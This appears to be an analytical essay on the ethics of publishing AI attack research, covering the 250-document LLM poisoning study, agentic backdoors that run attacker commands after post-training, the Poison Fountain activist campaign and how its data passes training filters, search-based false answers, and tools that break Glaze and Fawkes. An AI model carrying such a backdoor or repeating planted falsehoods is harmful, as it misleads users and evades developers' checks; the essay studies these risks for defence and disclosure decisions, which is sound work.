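Anthropic's headline was "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". The experiments do not support "of any size", because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and leading commercial models are much bigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that making a model produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach it a complex behavior, such as stealing data.

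A bigger gap concerns post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tested a simple version of post-training on the language-switching backdoor, using examples of German questions answered in English. The backdoor almost disappeared from the partly trained model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

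This test favoured defenders, who would not normally know which behaviour to correct. The researchers did not run this test on the gibberish backdoor, so they showed that a few documents can plant a backdoor but not that the backdoor would still be there when customers used the model.

### Tests in 2026

Later researchers mostly tested related attacks instead of repeating the original experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a much more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents, and then put the models through ordinary post-training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the harmful command in about half of attempts.

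However, this attack failed in all five runs with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts. These were single runs, but they suggest that creating a harmful backdoor that survives post-training takes far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also incorrectly write that Souly and colleagues' backdoors had survived post-training.

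Whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters more seems to depend on the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that in one fine-tuning attack, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Neither the number nor the percentage explains Hu and colleagues' results. When they used 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

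Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared, but it never did. After they added 100,000 similar but clean examples, it answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared. They argue that the clean examples help the model connect the behaviour with the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so the result supports Souly and colleagues' claim that clean data does not simply dilute poison.

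The evidence on model size is also mixed. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested fine-tuning attacks on 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who planted biased claims about companies, found that larger models kept less of the bias after post-training.

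A fixed number of documents is also the wrong measure for some kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model became worse at ordinary text as the share of poisoned data grew.

### Why the researchers published

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could make malicious people more likely to try poisoning. They give four reasons the risk is limited: they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, the attacks they used were already public, they released no code or data, and others had already argued that poisoning web data was practical.

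Anthropic's main argument for publishing the finding is that defenders act after attackers. An attacker has to plant the text before a developer collects it, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model, so Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". But a developer who wrongly believes that a huge dataset dilutes any poison may not inspect either.

This argument works well for models that developers have yet to train. It is weaker for existing models, whose data attackers may already have poisoned, because finding and removing the poison could mean searching the whole dataset again and retraining. Acting second also helps only if the developer can recognise the poison, and 250 documents are very few among the millions that a large model trains on.

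Anthropic adds that the result is less useful to attackers, because their main difficulty was getting text into a training dataset, not the number of documents they could insert. It says that someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether one long page works as well as 250 separate documents.

Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments through. The attacker may need to target more, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the original study averaged 1,680 tokens.

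The same calculation shows that the number of documents matters to an attacker too. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text would take about 155,000 documents, and to get that many through, an attacker would have to target about 120 million pages. An attacker who learns that 250 might be enough has a job 600 times smaller, though only for a simple backdoor. Anthropic says in its own post that the small number makes the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the result helps attackers little.

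Some of the publicity made the attack sound easier than it is. The Independent quoted two of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, as saying it would be "relatively easy" for an attacker to create 250 poisoned documents. Writing the documents is relatively easy, but getting them into a training dataset or making the backdoor last is not. Birchtree's blog post *LLMs can be poisoned* complains that people were sharing the study as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed. Overstating a result like this may encourage attackers who read only the headline, and it does little for developers, who will read the paper anyway.

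### What attackers gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for deciding whether publishing research will cause more misuse than it prevents. They wrote it after OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 language model in 2019 over fears of misuse. Both sides in that dispute borrowed arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because a software company can fix it within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that publication may not help defenders as often in AI.

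The first question is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Few attackers could have trained 72 models to discover that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow. But an attacker doesn't need to prove this, and could plant a few hundred documents and hope they work. If one attacker did discover the number, it would spread easily, because it fits in a single message. A government agency that discovered it would probably keep it secret.

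Researchers often add that somebody else would soon have published the same result, or that earlier papers had already revealed most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments, because if every team relied on them, the field would publish everything. They want each team to ask what it would like every team in the field to do. By this standard, Souly and colleagues' point that the attacks were already public should count for little.

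The framework also covers how well attackers can use what they read:

- Receptiveness is whether attackers will notice and understand the research. They probably would, because the main result fits in a headline and national newspapers reported it. Activists who wanted to sabotage AI training took up poisoning afterwards.
- Sufficiency is whether the publication contains everything needed to do harm. This one did not. An attacker would still have to get the text into a dataset, choose a harmful behaviour and make it survive post-training.
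- Transferability is whether knowledge for defence also helps attack, or the reverse. It works both ways here. Developers can use the number to decide how thorough their filters must be, and attackers can use the post-training results to see what their backdoor would have to survive.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. For this study, those attackers would be people who can spread text across thousands of websites but cannot afford to train a large model. Spammers and propaganda agencies may fit that description.

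### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, might have discovered the result without the paper. Anthropic helped discover it, and other large AI companies could afford the same experiments. Smaller developers and most university researchers could not, so they gained more from publication. The warning was still useful to large companies if they had assumed that training on more data made a model safer, and these companies employ people who can understand the paper and act on it.

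Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will look for a solution. The 250-document study drew interest quickly. In the month it came out, Sackley used it in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* to argue for more attention to where training data comes from. However, most of the later studies described above explored attacks or measured vulnerability. This research may lead to defences, but it does not guarantee them.

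It also matters whether a good solution exists. The weakness is partly built in, since models are useful because they can learn from rare examples. If a small number of documents is enough, a filter has to be nearly perfect. When a filter catches 90% of the poison, an attacker can plant 2,500 documents and still get 250 through. Some defences work partially. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting training text with another model removes gibberish-type poison but leaves about two thirds of planted false claims. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, which can stop a harmful command even if nobody has found the backdoor.

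The last factor is how easily a solution reaches everyone who needs it. A company that runs its own chatbot can replace a poisoned model for all its users at once, but retraining is expensive, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Poisoning therefore falls somewhere between an ordinary software flaw and the cases that worry Shevlane and Dafoe most, such as voice cloning, where protection would require millions of people to change their habits.

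They tentatively conclude that publication increases misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately leave out other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, so a paper might still be worth publishing if it would increase misuse.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these factors interact. It is only an illustration, and none of the numbers are estimates for the 250-document study.

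Let *p* be the chance that attackers already have the result or would find it at once without help. Let *Tp* be the number of months until a defence works if the researchers publish the result, and *Tw* the number if they withhold it. Attackers cause one unit of loss for every month in which they have the result and no defence works.

Publishing gives attackers the result from the start, so the loss is *Tp*. If the researchers withhold it, attackers have it only with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *Tw*. Publishing causes a smaller expected loss when *Tp* < *p* × *Tw*.

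Suppose a defence takes 6 months with publication and 24 months without it. Publishing is better only if *p* is greater than 6/24, or 0.25.

| Chance that attackers have the result anyway | Loss if published | Expected loss if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 21.6 |

If publication brought the defence forward only to 18 months, *p* would have to exceed 0.75. If it did not speed up the defence at all, publishing could at best equal withholding the result on this count, and only if attackers were certain to have the result already. Researchers who argue for publishing a flaw because attackers already know about it therefore also have to explain why publishing will produce a defence sooner.

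For the 250-document study, nobody can measure *p* or find out how long a defence would have taken without publication. An estimate of six months for *Tp* would have been too optimistic, at least for a complete defence. A year after the study came out, Hu and colleagues still wrote that developers could not guarantee clean data.

The example leaves out partial defences, which could reduce losses long before a complete solution arrives, and differences between attackers. An intelligence agency may already know the result while thousands of less skilled people do not, and publication would change only what the second group can do. Publicity might also attract new attackers, so monthly losses might not be equal.

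Delayed release is another omission. Suppose the researchers privately warn developers three months before publishing, and the defence still takes six months from the warning. Attackers are then certain to have the result for only three of those months. The expected loss is 3*p* + 3, which is less than the loss from withholding if *p* is above about 0.14. A private warning might not work as well as a public one, because it would leave out smaller developers and independent researchers, and it might leak. Still, Souly and colleagues do not mention warning other developers in their ethics statement, though a warning would have taken little effort.

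### Partial release and the follow-up study

The researchers partially limited the release by publishing the result without code or data. Shevlane and Dafoe note that code mostly helps less skilled attackers, because experts can rebuild it from a paper. Withholding it here gave little protection even against beginners, since Anthropic's post describes how the team made the poisoned documents. Using a backdoor that only produces gibberish protected people much better, because anyone who copies the method exactly gets something of little value and has to solve the harder problems alone.

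That choice makes publishing defensible. Developers were wrong about how safe they were, and correcting them did not require a harmful backdoor that worked on a finished product. The researchers could have corrected them just as well with a more accurate headline and an earlier warning to other companies.

Hu and colleagues' 2026 paper is harder to defend on these grounds. Two of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the 2025 study. This time the backdoor was harmful and survived post-training, and the team released its code. Their result gives developers a strong reason to monitor what agents do, but they could have made that point without releasing the code. Most of the 2025 team's reasons for thinking the risk was limited no longer applied, and the new paper has no ethics statement to replace them.

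## Who makes use of published attacks

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that their 250-document study might encourage malicious people to try poisoning. By January 2026, three months after the study appeared, a project named Poison Fountain was asking website owners to feed corrupted text and code to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI training. Its organisers are activists who openly say they want to do damage.

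### Poison Fountain's aims and organisers

On its website, the Poison Fountain project agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI is "a threat to the human species" and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". In *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, Landymore (2026) quotes an insider who told the technology news site The Register that nobody can stop AI now that it has spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

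The same insider told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies, but the insider had an interest in making the project look formidable. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service run by one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum. Other people mostly promoted the project, discussed it or doubted that it worked.

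There is little evidence that the organisers drew on published research. The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain”* reports at second hand that the 250-document study inspired them. This is plausible, because the timing fits and national newspapers had covered the study.

If the study by Souly and colleagues did inspire the people behind Poison Fountain, it gave them encouragement more than a method. Souly and colleagues put the same trigger phrase in all their poisoned documents, so the model was trained on one pattern repeatedly, while Poison Fountain produces different text or code each time, with different mistakes. Halder and colleagues found that general damage of this kind depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, and a few hundred documents are a negligible share of a large model's training data.

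### How far the corrupted data has spread

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples of Poison Fountain's output in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found that 68% of these had at least one serious error, such as an invented fact or a program with backwards logic. They found no errors in the rest.

They then searched the Common Crawl archive for the project's output. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 14 documents from the project's own address and none from the one independent site they checked that was passing on the corrupted data. These figures are minimums, because the researchers could check only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit.

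Developers filter web pages before training on them, but the usual filters are poor at catching this material. Zhang and colleagues ran the project's code through the filters behind StarCoder2, an open model for writing programs. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because they check whether code looks normal, not whether it works. StarCoder2's developers took their code from software repositories, not web pages, so this test does not show that the corrupted code would reach such a dataset.

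Three sets of filters accepted 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the project's text. Most rejections came from a single rule about how many words must contain letters, and that rule rejected genuine technical manuals even more often. Using AI to check the content did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same checklist as their human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92.

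The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a finished public training dataset, covering more than 443 million documents. They found one page of nonsense generated by Nepenthes, another activist tool, which traps crawlers in an endless series of such pages. They could not have found anything from Poison Fountain, because FineWeb's pages date from June 2025 or earlier.

There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged any trained model. Commercial developers do not publish what they collect or how they filter it, and a slight decline in a model's programming ability could have many causes. A developer who suspected poisoning could train two small models, one with and one without the suspicious documents, and compare them.

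Zhang and colleagues' work is dual use. They tested which features of a nonsense page help it get past each filter, so developers can learn what their filters miss and activists can learn what to change in their pages.

### False answers from web searches

Other activists have had more visible success by posting invented news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Their Reddit community, r/poisonai, began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One post said that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary presented Trump's death as fact to people who asked about it.

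The language model much more likely picked up the story through retrieval contamination than through damage to its training, although AdNews's word "absorbed" suggests the latter. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, described the false answer on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo relied on models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had come out the year before. Those models could not have learned the rabies story in training, but a search could find the posts. Dellinger also blames the AI for inventing connections between its sources.

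Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* is also mistitled. It quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and other leading chatbots were repeating the claim. No company retrains its chatbot that fast, so the chatbots must have got the claim by searching the web rather than from their training data.

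People can carry out this kind of attack without a research paper. Robbie Ford of Monash University in Australia told AdNews that it works much like companies' efforts to get their brands into AI answers. The harm can also be short-lived. DuckDuckGo, for example, appears to have corrected its summary.

Reddit has not acted against r/poisonai because it considers the posts "clearly satire". That judgement is reasonable for people who read the posts, since nobody lives to 205. It is less reasonable for people who see only the AI summary, which repeated the claim without the joke, as also happened with bixonimania.

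### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University defend some poisoning as protest in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff as *In the face of rampant AI* (2026). They hold that breaking the law can be justified when lawful practices cause serious injustice. They argue that poisoning AI companies' data may therefore be ethical civil disobedience if governments allow those companies to violate people's privacy, use creative work without permission and destroy jobs. They compare it with Rosa Parks refusing to give up her bus seat and with sabotage in labour disputes. They note that the legal status of poisoning is unclear, but that it may break computer misuse laws in the United States and Britain.

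The article is the clearest example of a published attack being used to argue for activism. To show that ordinary people could poison AI, the three researchers write that 250 documents could compromise models "of any size". This repeats the claim in Anthropic's headline, which the experiments did not support.

*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising text from AI systems, likewise presents poisoning as a response to unequal data ownership and privacy violations. It recommends poisoning as "a state of mind, not vigilantism", which leaves unclear what anyone should do.

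Poison Fountain is a poor example of civil disobedience. The Monash researchers rely on the philosopher John Rawls, who described civil disobedience as a public act in which people appeal to the majority's sense of justice and are willing to accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks, for example, acted in front of witnesses and was arrested. Poison Fountain announces its purpose, but its data works only if nobody recognises it, and its insider has given up on persuading lawmakers to stop AI.

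Sabotage is a closer comparison, and it can hurt people who have no part in the dispute. In one of the Monash researchers' examples, hotel workers who have a quarrel with the hotel put salt in the sugar bowls, which spoils the guests' coffee. If Poison Fountain succeeded, a programmer who asked a chatbot for help might get code with a hidden mistake, which could end up in software used by people who have never used a chatbot.

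The Monash researchers accept that this is a significant problem, because people trust AI systems too much and may keep trusting them as the answers get worse. Activists might reply that visible failures would teach people to be more careful. That could be true of the rabies story, which was easy to check, but it is much less likely for subtle errors meant to go unnoticed.

A poisoning campaign against the richest AI companies could also do most of its damage elsewhere. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the largest developers filter their data heavily, while the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often depend on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

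People who only want to protect their own work have a stronger case. Tuovinen and Halunen argue in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* that creators have no obligation to cooperate with companies that scrape the web, even if scraping is lawful. They have in mind tools such as Nightshade, which artists apply to their own pictures. But creators can refuse to cooperate without planting falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues report that by July 2025 more than a million customers of the web company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking is imperfect because some crawlers ignore requests to stay away, but it does not harm the model's users.

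Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that these methods amount to resistance at all. His example is an imaginary Cantonese-speaking cat in a top hat, which Google's AI search summaries were still describing as real in February. Tricks like this show that AI systems are easy to fool, but the tricks don't stop companies from using artists' work or filling the Internet with machine-made text.

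Poison Fountain's organisers could argue that if AI threatens all of humanity, slowing it down justifies some faulty code. That argument works only if the poison does slow AI down, and nothing suggests that it has. The plan also depends on harming users, because a model that still gives them good answers has not been damaged.

### Attacks in incident databases

Unlike activists, criminals usually don't announce what they are doing. To find out how often people exploit weaknesses in AI systems, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023, four of AI failures and two of ordinary security problems. They found six real incidents in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused proven harm.

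| Target | What the attackers did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter | Provoked it into inflammatory replies while it was learning from users | Users saw hate speech |
| Facebook's fact checks | Made small changes to posts to get past the filters | Users saw false claims about COVID-19 |
| remoteli.io, a Twitter bot | Sent messages that overrode its instructions | The bot behaved in ways its owner had not intended |
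| TikTok's moderation | Uploaded many versions of a video of a suicide | Users saw traumatising content |
| A Chinese local tax system | Fooled its face recognition | Thieves obtained $77 million through false invoices |
| PyTorch, a machine-learning library | Replaced one of its components with malicious code | An unknown number of people downloaded it |

Even this short list is somewhat too inclusive. The PyTorch attackers swapped one piece of software for another, an ordinary attack that happened to affect AI developers. None of the other five clearly depended on academic research. The altered Facebook posts resemble adversarial examples, but spammers were misspelling words to get past filters long before anyone studied adversarial examples in neural networks.

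Another 27 incidents met three of the conditions fully and the fourth in part. Most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more might have qualified, but the databases gave too little detail to tell. None of the incidents in any of these groups came from the two databases of ordinary security problems.

Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that the problem was probably still small, but they don't treat their count as reliable. Victims may have kept quiet to protect their reputations, reports may have appeared in places they didn't search, and the search terms may have missed incidents described in other words. The search is also three years old, and far more people and companies use AI now.

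*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared 320 incidents recorded up to the end of 2024 with 260 academic papers. Most of the incidents involved harmful or offensive content, while the papers mostly covered technical weaknesses. Attackers may have little use for the methods that researchers publish. But the incidents come from a database that relies on reports from journalists, users and researchers, who can easily take a screenshot of an offensive answer but may never discover a backdoor.

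The same study gives a reason to expect gaps in the record. Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined, 36% had no established way for outsiders to report a security flaw. Someone who noticed an attack on one of their products might not know whom to tell.

### How likely an attack is in practice

Some security researchers had already argued that their field was studying the wrong attackers. In 2023 Apruzzese and colleagues published *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Researchers compute gradients to find the most effective change to an input. According to Raff, Benaroch and Farris in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Apruzzese and colleagues asked researchers to consider what an attack costs. An attacker who can get past a filter with a blurred picture has no reason to compute gradients.

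In a paper at a 2025 AI ethics conference, Raff and colleagues took up the same question for companies. Making a model resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company needs to know whether it will face enough attacks to justify the loss. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, all mistakes are equally bad, and the resistant model is equally accurate on attacks and ordinary inputs, the company breaks even when the loss of accuracy equals *A* × *p*.

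For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to less than 0.01 points, and protection is hardly ever worth having. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, attacks on one input in 10,000 justify a loss of about 0.94 points, almost the same as in the first case. The formula leaves out the extra cost of training the resistant model.

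Nobody knows *p* for most systems, so Raff and colleagues relied on their own judgement. They rated adversarial examples as a realistic threat when the attacker can at least send inputs to the model and see the results. They put the chance of poisoning close to zero for the average company, but made exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many other businesses use.

Their rating of poisoning makes the most sense for a company that collects and labels its own data, since an attacker would have to break in or get hired to tamper with it. It makes less sense for developers who train on the public web, where Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could buy control of part of a dataset for $60.

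Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight cases described as real-world attacks. Most were demonstrations by academics or security specialists. The Chinese tax fraud was the only one in which criminals caused a proven loss, and they used stolen photographs and faked video. Raff and colleagues looked for poisoning by attackers who lacked full knowledge of the victim's system and found none. They excluded Tay because people manipulated it by hand, although it is the clearest case of harmful poisoning in either review.

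### Where attackers get their ideas

A low count of incidents does not prove that publishing attacks is safe. A successful backdoor may go unnoticed for years, and a company that finds one may not tell anybody. The count also leaves out attacks that never happened because a paper had warned the potential victims. After Carlini and colleagues reported that expired domains could be used to poison datasets, the maintainers of six datasets added checksums. If nobody ever poisons those datasets that way, it will be impossible to tell whether the checksums deterred an attacker or no one was planning an attack.

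The databases also rarely record how attackers learned what to do. An attack that resembles a published one may have been devised independently. Raff and colleagues describe how people outside the antivirus company Cylance got malicious files past its detector by adding text from files that the detector classified as safe. They had rediscovered a trick against spam filters that researchers had described in 2005, along with possible defences. Cylance's detector was still vulnerable more than a decade after that work was published, and the people who beat it had apparently not needed the old papers.

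Better evidence would have to come from the attacks. Investigators could look for code copied from a research team's release, a trigger phrase taken from a paper, or messages in which the attackers discuss what they have read. AI companies and security agencies are the most likely to have this material. Their threat reports would be much more useful to researchers deciding whether to publish if they included the source of an attack's method as well as its effects.

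## Breaking tools that protect artists and hide faces

Some people use attacks on machine learning to protect themselves. Artists use tools that alter their pictures before they post them, so that image generators cannot learn to copy their style. Other people use similar tools on photographs of themselves to stop face-recognition companies from identifying them. Security research calls these users attackers and the company that collects their pictures the defender. Researchers who defeat such a tool may expose the people who rely on it.

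### How the tools alter pictures

Face-recognition companies collect named photographs from the web, and their software turns each face into a list of numbers describing its features. To identify someone in a new photograph, perhaps from a security camera, the software looks for the stored face with the most similar numbers. Fawkes, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in July 2020, makes small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. The changes shift the numbers, so the system links the person's name to features that do not appear in ordinary photographs of them and fails to recognize them in a new one. LowKey, released in January 2021, works on the same principle.

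Glaze, from the same Chicago group, protects artists against style mimicry. Someone can imitate an artist by further training an existing image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe "style cloaks", barely perceptible changes that artists add to pictures before sharing them. In an example from the Glaze Project, a cloaked realistic charcoal portrait looks the same to people, but a model treats it as an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock. A generator trained on such pictures learns the wrong style.

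The group's other tool for artists, Nightshade, attacks the image generator more directly. It alters pictures so that they still seem to match their captions, but the model processes them as something else. After training on enough of these pictures, the model gives wrong results when anyone asks for the subject in the captions. *Nightshade* (2023) presents this as a way to make companies respect requests not to train on someone's work. Glaze mainly hinders a person who is copying one artist, while Nightshade can damage a model for all its users, as mass poisoning campaigns try to do.

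Cloaking one picture with these tools can take hours, according to Scientific American, and Glaze's changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Artists accept these drawbacks because they expect protection. Glaze's developers originally reported that it prevented mimicry more than 92% of the time in typical conditions and 85% of the time against attempts to overcome it, according to VentureBeat.

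### How face recognition overcame Fawkes

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one celebrity stood in for a user of the tool. The researchers altered 70% of that person's photographs to represent those the person had posted online, and left the rest unaltered to represent photographs that someone else might take later. They repeated the test with 20 celebrities.

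The tools worked against one older face-recognition model, which misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of the new photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The researchers then showed two ways a company could overcome the protection.

A company that knows about a face-hiding tool can run it on photographs it already has, then train its model to recognise the original and altered versions as the same person. A model trained this way recognised protected people as accurately as unprotected people. The researchers also built a detector that found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. They warned that the police might target people whose photographs show that they tried to hide.

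A company can also ignore the tools and wait for better models. The original Fawkes substantially affected only the model it was designed to fool. An April 2021 update produced a 100% error rate on a newer model but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before the update. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a face-recognition model the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model OpenAI had released the same month as LowKey.

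The Fawkes update did not help people who had already posted pictures protected with the original version. When the researchers protected half of a person's pictures with each version, the newer model's error rate fell from 100% to 6%. A single unprotected picture could also greatly weaken the protection. Fawkes had reached 500,000 downloads by April 2021, so many people may have overestimated their privacy.

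The experiments may have made the company's task easier than it would be in real life, because the photographs came from a curated collection and only one person at a time was using a tool. But other choices favoured the tools' users. All the photographs were already aligned and the same size, so the alterations did not have to survive a company's unknown processing. The researchers also counted only the model's first guess, while the police may accept a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that no poisoning tool can protect people from face recognition and that people need legislation instead. The experiments alone do not prove this general conclusion, which also rests on the reasonable assumption that face recognition will keep improving faster than people's faces change.

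They also point out that a company could train only on pictures posted before these tools existed. Most people have such pictures online, so even a perfect version of Fawkes would have come too late for them, and the researchers who broke it took away very little protection.

### Imitating protected art

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the Fawkes study.

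For each of five historical and five contemporary artists, the team trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures and asked it for ten new images. They tried four ways of getting around the protection, mostly by cleaning the pictures with existing software before training. Five paid online workers then compared each image with one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures, and chose the better one. The workers would choose the image based on protected pictures about 50% of the time if a tool gave no protection, and almost never if it gave very strong protection.

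The most effective method had a median score above 40% against all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This answered an objection to an earlier attack, IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had found that IMPRESS had little effect on artists who were not already well represented in the generator's training data.

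Glaze was weaker than its makers had reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues got a score of 30% using a common training program that differed slightly from the makers' own, while the makers' results implied 10% at most. But 30% is well below 50%, so Glaze gave some protection against people who didn't try to get around it.

Most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of these tools. A few agreed that the methods had worked on their own styles, but they were too few for a proper analysis. The researchers defend their use of online workers by arguing that ordinary people buy art, so an imitation that convinces them could cost an artist money. That is a fair argument about sales, but artists are better judges of whether an imitation captures what is distinctive about their work.

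An IRB approved the survey. The researchers displayed contemporary art only with the artist's permission and kept the other artists anonymous. Research of this kind should have permission both to display a picture and to train a model to imitate it, since the first does not include the second.

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools about their results before publishing. Glaze 2.0 came out after they had finished their survey, and they found that it did not stop their methods either. Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, which was designed to resist those methods.

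The Glaze Project thanked the researchers and confirmed that their most effective method removed much of the protection from version 1 and some from version 2. It added that the method often damaged pictures, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The project had first tested its own copy of the attack. After the researchers shared their code, it acknowledged that their code produced better images than its own copy had.

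The two sides still disagree about whether imperfect tools are worth having. Hönig and colleagues claimed that a weak tool can leave artists worse off if it persuades them to release work they would otherwise have kept private. The Glaze Project takes them to be making the broader claim that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compares Glaze to spam filters and virus scanners, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them.

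Glaze may stop a careless imitator, and artists who have to post pictures to find customers lose only some time and image quality by using it. But those who start posting because of Glaze take on a risk that the tool cannot remove. Neither side has shown how many artists are in each position.

### LightShed and the tools in 2026

A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) described a method that recognises protected pictures and removes the protection. The researchers ran ordinary pictures through the public tools and trained a model to recognise the patterns the tools left behind. The model detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones. A single model could recognise the patterns of several tools.

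The makers of Glaze keep its code private to make attacks like this harder. But they have to let artists use the program, and anyone who can run it can produce as many altered pictures as they need to study its effects.

LightShed also weakens one of the arguments for Nightshade. The *Nightshade* paper argued that artists would benefit even if companies could detect the altered pictures, because a company that discarded those pictures would be doing what the artists wanted. With LightShed, a company can instead remove the alteration and train on the picture, though it could hardly claim that it did not know the artist objected.

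Foerster told the University of Cambridge that researchers must tell artists they are still at risk. Her colleague Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses". In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, the team said it had followed "strict responsible disclosure protocols", but that phrase doesn't specify whom it told or when.

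The LightShed website offers the code only by email, for research. This restriction is sensible because an imitator without the code would have to train a similar model, which is harder than using existing software as Hönig's team did. However, the restriction would not stop a large AI company from building its own version.

The website also lists more than 8.8 million combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade, and both tools are still available. In November 2026 the home page, Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered Glaze 2.2 for Windows and announced only one improvement, support for newer graphics cards.

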